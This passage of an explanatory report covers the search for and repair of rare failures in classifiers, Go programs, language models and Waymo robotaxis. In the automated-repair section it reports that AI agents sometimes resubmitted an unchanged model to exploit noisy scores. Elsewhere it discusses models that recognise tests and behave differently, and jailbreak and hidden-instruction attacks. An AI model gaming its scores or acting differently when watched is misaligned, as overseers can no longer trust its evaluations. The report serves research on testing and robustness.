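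When failures are rare, the replies that even an accurate judge flags can be mostly false alarms. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, tested a GPT-4o judge on 400 examples, half of them harmful. It caught every harmful one and had an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.98. This corresponds to about 8 false alarms among the 200 harmless examples, or 4%. If the same judge reviewed 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, with the same error rates, it would flag all 100 and about 400 harmless ones, so about four out of five flagged replies would be false alarms. Llama Guard 4 had a much higher false alarm rate in the same study, flagging 224 of 520 harmless prompts.

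A search makes a judge's errors worse because it keeps whatever the judge marks as a failure. A generator that learns from the judge's scores will learn to trigger false alarms if they are easier to produce than real failures. Samvelyan and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge pick the worse of two replies instead of giving a score. They cite evidence that language models' judgements match people's more often on such comparisons. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher. For the final count, the researchers used different judges from the one that had guided the search, so a prompt that exploited a quirk of the first judge would not automatically count as a success.

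Answers are much easier to judge when the question has a reference answer. In the human evaluation of ProbeLLM, the checkers agreed with every verdict they reviewed, and the errors were in the questions and reference answers. The simulator in the study of goal protection also reduces the need for a judge, since fixed rules determine whether an action took effect. But a judge still had to interpret what the targets wrote. The paper describes five disagreements over the judge's verdicts, and in three of them the judge had counted a polite request from the target as a threat.

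In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of language models that judge replies. Even without such a framework, a developer can have people label a random sample of the replies, including some the judge passed, to find failures it missed.

### Tests that the target recognises

A language model may notice that a test scenario is artificial, for example because a company has an implausible name or all the evidence of a scandal arrives in one email. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so the current figure could well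 be higher.

A target model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. It may also behave better, so the test misses failures, or treat the scenario as fiction and act out a harmful role, so the test records a failure that would not occur in real use. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test misses some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

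Testers can measure how much recognising a test changes a target's behaviour by presenting the same decision in an obviously artificial scenario and in one built from real documents and working tools. If the target behaves the same way in both, recognition probably matters little for that behaviour. The result applies only to the version they tested, and building realistic scenarios takes much more work than generating artificial ones. A search can also make the problem worse without anyone noticing. If a target behaves badly mainly in scenarios it takes for fiction, a generator rewarded only on the judge's score will produce more and more of those scenarios.

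## Before-and-after studies of training on the failures found

Suppose the developers of the sign classifier retrain it on their 900 failing images, with correct labels, and it gets all 900 right. It may only have memorised those images, or it may also have learned to recognise stop signs in headlight glare or become harder to fool in general.

Developers need a different test for each of these. Re-running the classifier on the 900 images shows only whether those inputs still fail. New photographs of signs in glare show whether the failure mode is gone. To test for the general weakness, developers have to run a fresh search against the repaired classifier, with at least as much effort as the first time. The search will usually find some failures, so they should compare how much time or computing power it takes to find each one before and after the repair. The gain of 77.5 percentage points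 that Vekariya and colleagues measured doesn't show whether the general weakness remains, because the fuzzer had found the test images by searching the original networks.

### The formula of adversarial training

Adversarial training combines search and repair in a single procedure. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, using the same symbols as for the projected-gradient attack:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

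E stands for the average over the training examples. The inner part is the attack's search for the worst permitted alteration, with the weights θ fixed. The outer part then keeps that alteration, δ*, and changes the weights to reduce the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ, *x* + δ*, *y*)

Here the gradient is taken with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, and η is a small step size. *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows both steps within one training iteration, first with the target's weights frozen and then with the weights free to change. Each update changes the classifier slightly, so the next inner search starts afresh. But every search is limited to *S*, the set of alterations the developers chose.

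A classifier with two inputs shows how adversarial training changes the weights. It calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and answers "stop" if the result is positive. For one image of a stop sign, *x*₁ is 0.50 and *x*₂ is 0.05, and the search may change each input by up to 0.10. With both weights at 1, the result is 0.55 for the original image and 0.35 after the worst alteration, which lowers the inputs to 0.40 and −0.05. Raising *w*₂ to 2 would increase the result for the original image to 0.60 but reduce the result for the altered image to 0.30. Ordinary training therefore raises *w*₂, while adversarial training pushes it towards zero.

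The second input was a weak but useful clue, and a network that doesn't use thousands of such clues can lose accuracy on ordinary images. The other main drawback is the amount of computation. An inner search with ten steps needs ten gradient calculations before each update, so training takes about eleven times as long. The protection also may not extend beyond *S*. Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier performed much worse on foggy images after adversarial training.

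### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

The usual benchmark for image defences is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews the research behind it. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they re-tested more than 50 defended models. All but one scored lower accuracy under attack than their developers had claimed, often by more than 10 percentage points.

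Scores on the standard benchmarks have risen steadily, but new attacks still disprove claims that defences are robust. Talluri describes two examples from 2025. Kassis and colleagues found that defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it lost their apparent robustness once the attack calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the defence's random choices enough times. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

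Robustness to one kind of alteration is also a poor guide to robustness to others. In 2023 Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average performance had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing under the worst of the attacks. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. This figure comes from a single researcher presenting a new testing tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

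Designing an attack on a new defence still takes expert work. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could do this work, and the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real implementations. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 13% figure may be out of date.

### One round of human-written questions

People can write adversarial data without any limit like *S*, so training on it might fix more than failures on a few pixel patterns. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups, which wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages for the same base pay. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model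 involved. The first two groups earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per passage. They made one from the questions that had fooled BERT, one from a random sample of that group's questions, whether or not they had fooled it, and one from ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after training a BERT model on each:

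| Test set | Ordinary questions | Random adversarial questions | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adversarial questions, written against RoBERTa | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.1 | 30.3 | 23.5 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 56.4 | 51.9 | 42.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 28.6 | 24.7 | 16.1 |

Training on adversarial data improved scores on adversarial tests but usually lowered them elsewhere. Ordinary data gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them. DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset itself collected adversarially, was an exception for some models. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones made the losses smaller, but BERT trained with the questions that had fooled it still scored 9 points lower on SQuAD than BERT trained with ordinary ones.

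The workers' incentives explain part of this. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking for them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets less practice with a common kind of question.

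Wrong labels may also help explain why training on the random sample gave better results on most tests, even some adversarial ones. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. Labelling mistakes can be counted as successful attacks, as in Adversarial NLI, so the questions that fooled BERT probably contain more of them than the random sample does.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

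Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round was too short. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference, the task in Adversarial NLI, using only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote hypotheses with no model in the loop. A second group wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third against a copy that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 remained after at least three other workers checked each one.

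For the final test, the researchers and five other experts wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages without trying to fool a model. Models trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds, and models trained on adversarial data did better after that. After 20 rounds, the model from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect, but by the end a small number of them was more useful for training than many ordinary ones.

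The third group's workers always faced the latest model, so they also searched afresh in every round. They fooled it less and less often. The second group's success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly constant, so tiredness or a lack of ideas doesn't explain the decline. Retraining had made the model harder to fool, at least on these ten passages.

The number of rounds can explain only part of the difference from the question-answering study. The second group attacked a fixed model, as the workers of Kaushik and colleagues did, and after 20 rounds its data also gave better results than ordinary data. The number of examples per passage probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700, compared with about three in the question-answering study. After writing a few dozen hypotheses about one passage, ordinary workers mostly repeat patterns the model has already learned,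 while workers who have to fool it keep looking for something new. The adversarial examples were indeed more varied and more complex.

The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new hypotheses about the passages used in training. On two other inference datasets, training on any of the three kinds of data barely changed the model's performance. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Many rounds of adversarial data can cover a small domain thoroughly, but neither study shows a general improvement on ordinary text from elsewhere.

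### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much effort a new search for failures takes. A language model continues a story by one sentence, and a classifier is meant to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through. In one example, a character insists that his hand is fine, and another replies, "It's your only one!"

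The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training snippets by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, which added 12,514 snippets that the classifier had accepted.
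3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. This added 4,904.

People labelled all of these, and many turned out to be harmless. Afterwards, contractors attacked the first and the final classifier again. The average time to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 31 to 67). The tool offset most of this gain, since contractors using it against the final classifier needed 26 minutes, not much more than the 20 minutes they needed against the first classifier without it.

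On ordinary story continuations, training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 random snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both used a threshold so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, which left hardly any room for improvement. With so few misses, the test also could not have detected a modest change. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, measuring the miss rate to within 20% would take about 96 misses, or nearly five million labelled snippets.

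Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses that training had not fixed rather than new ones it had created. The severity of the failures found depended on who was searching. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a reference to a character who had already died, but when Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, with different tactics, they found failures that involved direct injuries. A longer search time for one group of testers therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier will hold up against another group.

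### A strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

The best-documented series of studies in which a system was repaired and then searched again for failures comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent has occupied every empty point next to it. Go programs have played far better than any person for years. The rules determine who has won, so they serve as the oracle.

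*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. When planning ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

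The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack.

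The second adversary found a much deeper weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses all of it at once. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

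Human experts learned the strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without help from a computer. This makes the failure more important than most adversarial inputs, which only a machine can construct. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to avoid this failure.

KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested the repaired versions. The original adversary won no games against the December 2023 version, so a regression test would have shown complete success. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired program. They also built their own defence, in which the program and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In the table,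 visits are the positions that the program examines per move, and the last column compares the adversary's computing power with that of its target.

| Target | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Visits | Adversary's share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 97% | 4,096 | under 14% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 47% | 4,096 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65% | 4,096 | – |
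| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 512 | under 5% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer added this attack and the newer ring attack to the training data in February 2024, but three months later a version of the ring attack with a larger ring still worked.

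The program from the nine-round defence usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but lost to new ones. Nearly all of the new adversaries used the ring again but changed its size or the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variants equally easy to defend against, but the program seems to have learned each shape more or less separately, so the training fixed its responses to many inputs and left the failure mode in place.

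The defences had some effect. Adversaries won less often against the repaired programs at high numbers of visits, and the separately trained adversary did much worse when its target searched longer. Win rates also depend on how long each adversary trained, which is probably why the win rate was higher in December 2023 than in May, even though KataGo had received more than twice as much adversarial training by December.

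Tseng and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one KataGo uses, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots. They had chosen Go because it should be an easy case. Unlike a spam filter or a chatbot, a Go program faces an attacker who can only make legal moves, and it does not have to sacrifice ordinary playing strength to be robust.

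### Automated repair of language models

Language models can now carry out the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. Five agents worked in parallel and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the target partly on its own output.

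The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. Each benchmark's value was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the model closed, so improving from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these values, so a method had to work on all the benchmarks. Values of 0.5 and 0.02, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of only 0.1. Requiring improvement on all of them mattered because repairs trained against a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

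For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The repairs still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had made proposals, the repairs also beat the researchers' best ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because they could choose the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. In 26 of the 1,601 runs, agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score.

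After the repair, Chen and colleagues ran a limited new search for failures, using Petri audits of up to five turns on the repaired models. These did better than the original models on almost every failure. The audits are stronger evidence than a fixed test set because the auditor responds to what the repaired model writes. But neither the audits nor the unseen benchmarks involved training a new attack against the repaired model, the step that defeated every defence in Go.

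Such an attack can change the result for language models too. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues on an attack that tried to make a model's reply begin with words of agreement. When they replaced this goal with one based on the replies the model was likely to give, the attack success rate against a defended model rose from 2% to 50%. Of the ten failures, jailbreaks and hidden instructions most need this kind of test, because real attackers will adapt to a repair. For a failure such as sycophancy, which ordinary users provoke without trying, the audits may be closer to actual use.

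In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the Opus model scored 65% for alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents were maximising the Petri score, so it was not an independent check in this experiment.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and so create false confidence. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to reduce this risk, so that they could judge repairs by benchmark scores rather than opinion. This limits what the agents can repair, because an undiscovered rare failure has no benchmark. The agents have nothing to train against until someone finds the failure, by searching or by accident.

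## What deployed systems show about where edge cases come from

Someone has to find a failure before anyone can repair it, and the claim about adversarial data is that deliberate search does much of the finding. Records of failures in use offer a check on this, because some of them show who noticed the problem first. Developers who don't search can still learn of edge cases from five other sources:

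- Fleet and user logs record what a system did in normal use, mostly in ordinary situations.
- Incident reports come from police, passengers, journalists and the companies themselves. Operators of automated cars in the United States must report certain crashes. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, learned from the robotaxi company Waymo that one of its cars had struck a child near a Santa Monica school earlier the same day. The required written report followed five days later.
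- In expert hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong before it does. The list can include events that have never happened, but only those that somebody thinks of. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise industry standards for relying on specifically identified hazards, because a car without a driver has to cope with an open world.
- Chance discovery happens when someone who isn't looking for a failure sees one, for example a passer-by who films a car.
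- Deliberate attacks come from outsiders who want the system to fail, including criminals and the participants in paid contests.

Driving failures are especially well documented because manufacturers have to explain each recall to NHTSA in writing. Waymo has filed several of these reports.

### Chains and gates

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 robotaxis because some had driven into chains, gates and similar barriers. All the cars had received new software by the end of 2024, so the recall was a formality. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives Waymo's account. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 based on incident reports, and asked about seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the collisions.

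Waymo says its internal safety processes had already identified these barriers as a weakness, and that it was updating its software when the investigation began. The company doesn't say whether those processes relied on collisions, logs or simulation, so it is unclear which of these revealed the weakness first.

A scenario search could easily have represented this situation, but only if someone had thought to put a chain in the simulator. The template would be a driveway with a barrier across it. The search would vary the barrier's height, thickness and colour, the light, and the car's speed, and would count contact with the barrier as a failure.

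Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded afterward. A simple simulator that gives the software a list of nearby objects can test the response. Testing detection requires realistic camera and laser data for a thin chain, which is much harder to simulate.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had slowed or stopped for a bus and then driven on too early.

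NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus, and moved the car out of the way. The failure came from the interaction between two features that were each reasonable by themselves.

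The failure came to light in several ways at almost the same time. Waymo's field monitoring detected an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus as children were getting off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report on the Atlanta incident as the reason for the agency's investigation. The Atlanta incident may be separate from the event Waymo detected, because the Atlanta car initially stopped, whereas Waymo's description mentions only slowing.

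School districts then supplied most of the cases. Austin's district reported 19 violations, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's had counted six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The new release can't have caused any of the six that happened before its September rollout.

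A search could have represented this failure too, but only if its oracle included the traffic rule itself, which a car breaks by driving past while the stop arm is out. No car hit anyone, so miss distance would have given the search little guidance. The simulated encounter would also have had to last long enough for the software to start treating the waiting car as an obstacle. Since the behaviour first appeared with one release, running the old and new versions on the same bus encounters might have revealed it before deployment. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS this way.

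A later case shows the limits of testing the driving software alone. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. A search could include this failure by treating a wrong answer as a disturbance with some probability, like the sensor noise in adaptive stress testing, but its developers would first have to treat the assistant as part of the system being tested.

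### Six recalls compared

The comparison also includes four other NHTSA reports. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) concerns a utility pole in an alley. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones. The last column of the table is an assessment of what a search would have needed, and does not come from the reports.

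| Failure | Vehicles | Events in Waymo's account | What a scenario search would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup truck | 444 | Two collisions with the same truck | A towed vehicle that doesn't follow the tow truck's path |
| Utility pole | 672 | One collision | Errors in the car's map |
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Realistic sensor data for thin objects |
| School buses | 3,067 | One event found by field monitoring, then 12 citations | A traffic rule as the oracle |
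| Flooded roads | 3,791 | One car that drove into floodwater | A model of water depth |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries into construction zones on three days | Temporary signs and cones, with other hazards nearby |

The utility pole is the clearest example of a corner case in BSI's sense. Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold: the pole stood within the road area with no hard edge marked on the map, the software had given it a low damage score, it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. A search that varied the scene but always gave the car a correct map would not have produced this combination.

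None of the six reports mentions an attacker. This is evidence against the second reading of the claim, that constructed inputs cause a large share of failures in deployed systems. But the reports cover only one company's robotaxis, so they provide little evidence about spam filters or chatbots.

The table includes only recalls, which cover software that has already reached the road. If a simulator reveals a failure before release, the developers repair it and no recall follows, so readers can't tell from the table how many failures Waymo's simulations found. Events on public roads figure in every account, but that isn't enough to favour field monitoring and incident reports over simulation.

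### Incidents and encounters that nobody counts

Field records also omit some failures that did happen on the road. Waymo's chronology of the flood recall starts on 20 April 2026, when floodwater in San Antonio swept away an empty robotaxi. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions another empty car that had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. The recall covers only higher-speed roads, which may be why Waymo left this incident out, but anyone counting flood failures from the recall report would miss it. The school-bus failures were unusually visible because buses can carry cameras that film passing traffic. A car that misjudges a puddle on an empty street at night leaves no such record outside the company's logs. After a single media report, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before,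 because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The number of encounters is usually missing as well. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes a new NHTSA inquiry into whether Waymo's repair worked, prompted by most of the known violations having happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most violations could fall after the repair even if it lowered their rate. If there were 10 violations in the two months before and 15 in the eight months after, 60% would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to less than 2. A fair comparison would divide the violations in each period by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

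Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026 has a similar weakness, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation and few school buses run during the summer holidays. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of Austin's 19 cases came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. The last cars received the update on 17 November, so the cars in some of those five cases may still have been running the old software.

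### What a count by source would need

Waymo wrote its recall reports to meet a legal duty, and they are a poor basis for comparing sources of edge cases. A proper comparison would track one version of one system while logs, incident reports, expert analysis, outside attackers and a search program were all in use. For each failure mode, it would record every source that revealed it, not just the first, and how frequent and severe the failure is in operation. It would also need to include failures found before release and the money spent on each source. Otherwise, a fleet of 3,000 cars would look more effective than a team of five testers simply because of its size.

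The result would still depend on how "edge case" is defined. Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi incidents, including those with school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are fairly common. Koopman would count them if those situations were under-represented in the training data. The school-bus failure would therefore be an edge case found by field monitoring under his definition, but not under the stricter one.

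If the sources find failures independently, the overlap between them also gives an estimate of how many they have all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose log analysis finds 40 failure modes, a simulation search finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The search found 12 of the 40 modes known from the logs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failure modes, there are about 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different modes, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some failures are easy for both methods to find, because they inflate the overlap. It also leaves out failures that neither method can find.

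### Koopman's heavy-tail objection

Fixing every failure found in testing might still do little for safety. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and developers who drive it a billion test miles and fix everything they find.

Suppose a car meets a surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the developers will meet each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. But the same overall rate could come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The test would then reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

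If a kind of surprise occurs λ times per mile on average, the probability that it doesn't occur in *T* miles is *e*^(−λ*T*). When all kinds are equally common and every repair works, this is also the expected share of the original risk that remains after testing. That share is *e*⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, in the first case and *e*^(−0.01), or 99%, in the second. Halving the risk in the second case would take 69 billion miles, or more than 660 years for Waymo's fleet at two million miles a week.

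Some real surprises are more common than others, so developers meet the common ones first, and progress slows as they fix them. The recalls fit this pattern, since vehicles encounter buses, floods and construction zones far more often than once every 100 billion miles. But the recalls don't prove that the distribution has a heavy tail, because a fleet would meet its common failures first whether or not the tail is heavy. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slides.

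### Replies to the objection

The calculation assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own repair. If the 100,000 kinds belonged to 100 families of 1,000, and one repair fixed a whole family, each family would turn up once in 100 million miles and the second case would reduce to the first. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman similarly recommends using observed road data to hypothesise whole classes of unusual situations. A discovery platform does this automatically when it varies a known failure.

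A single repair may not fix a whole family of failures. In Go, programs that had learned to defend against one form of the ring attack still lost to other forms. In June 2026, Waymo updated how its cars handle freeway construction zones, but it issued another recall later that year because cars could enter closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is harder to correct in systems that learn the driving task end to end, and cites a report on an Austin school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses.

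Developers can also concentrate their tests on rare failures, the aim described in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, instead of waiting for surprises on the road. A simulator can produce a flooded road a thousand times in an afternoon. A search can also combine known elements in ways that nobody planned, so Koopman's objection that simulation only tests what somebody has thought of is too strong for combinations. However, a search can't add floodwater to a simulator that has no model of it.

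Another reply is to act on near misses before losses occur. Suppose each of the 100,000 kinds of surprise causes a serious loss once in 100 billion miles but a near miss once in a billion. Over a billion miles, near misses would reveal 63% of them, compared with 1% if developers waited for losses. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider this a possible safety argument but warn that several vehicles may meet the same edge case at about the same time. Waymo called its towed-truck situation "exceptionally rare", yet a second car hit the same truck several minutes after the first. On one day in May 2026, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes with active construction. Developers can hardly analyse the first event, write a repair and install it before the next car arrives.

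The remaining option is to make a car behave safely in situations it can't handle, by slowing down, stopping or asking for help. Koopman regards remote assistants as essential for this. The car has to recognise that it needs help, and the assistant needs enough information, time and control to provide it. Requests can also arrive from many cars at once, for example during a power cut. The Austin car recognised that it needed help, which Koopman considers a huge technical challenge, but the system failed at the next step.

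### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands. A harmful reply that never appears in the evaluation may therefore occur many times on the first day of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test in which no failure occurs.

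Jones and colleagues' method uses the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability *p* of a query is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Measuring *p* distinguishes a query with *p* = 0 from one with *p* = 0.001, which a single harmless reply cannot do. For most of their experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful text. This takes a single run of the model, whereas estimating it by sampling might take millions of replies.

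They then looked at how the worst queries get worse as their number grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. To forecast it, they convert each *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

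log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. They extend the line to *S*(ψ) = 1/*n* and convert the score at that point back into a probability. Because the line is straight, −log *Q*(*n*) changes as a power of *n*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, when *n* increases tenfold, and extending the line continues this trend. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour in roughly one reply out of 60, even though the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared in a single reply to each of the 1,000 test queries.

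The highest elicitation probability isn't the only risk. Jones and colleagues also calculate the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of *n* replies shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

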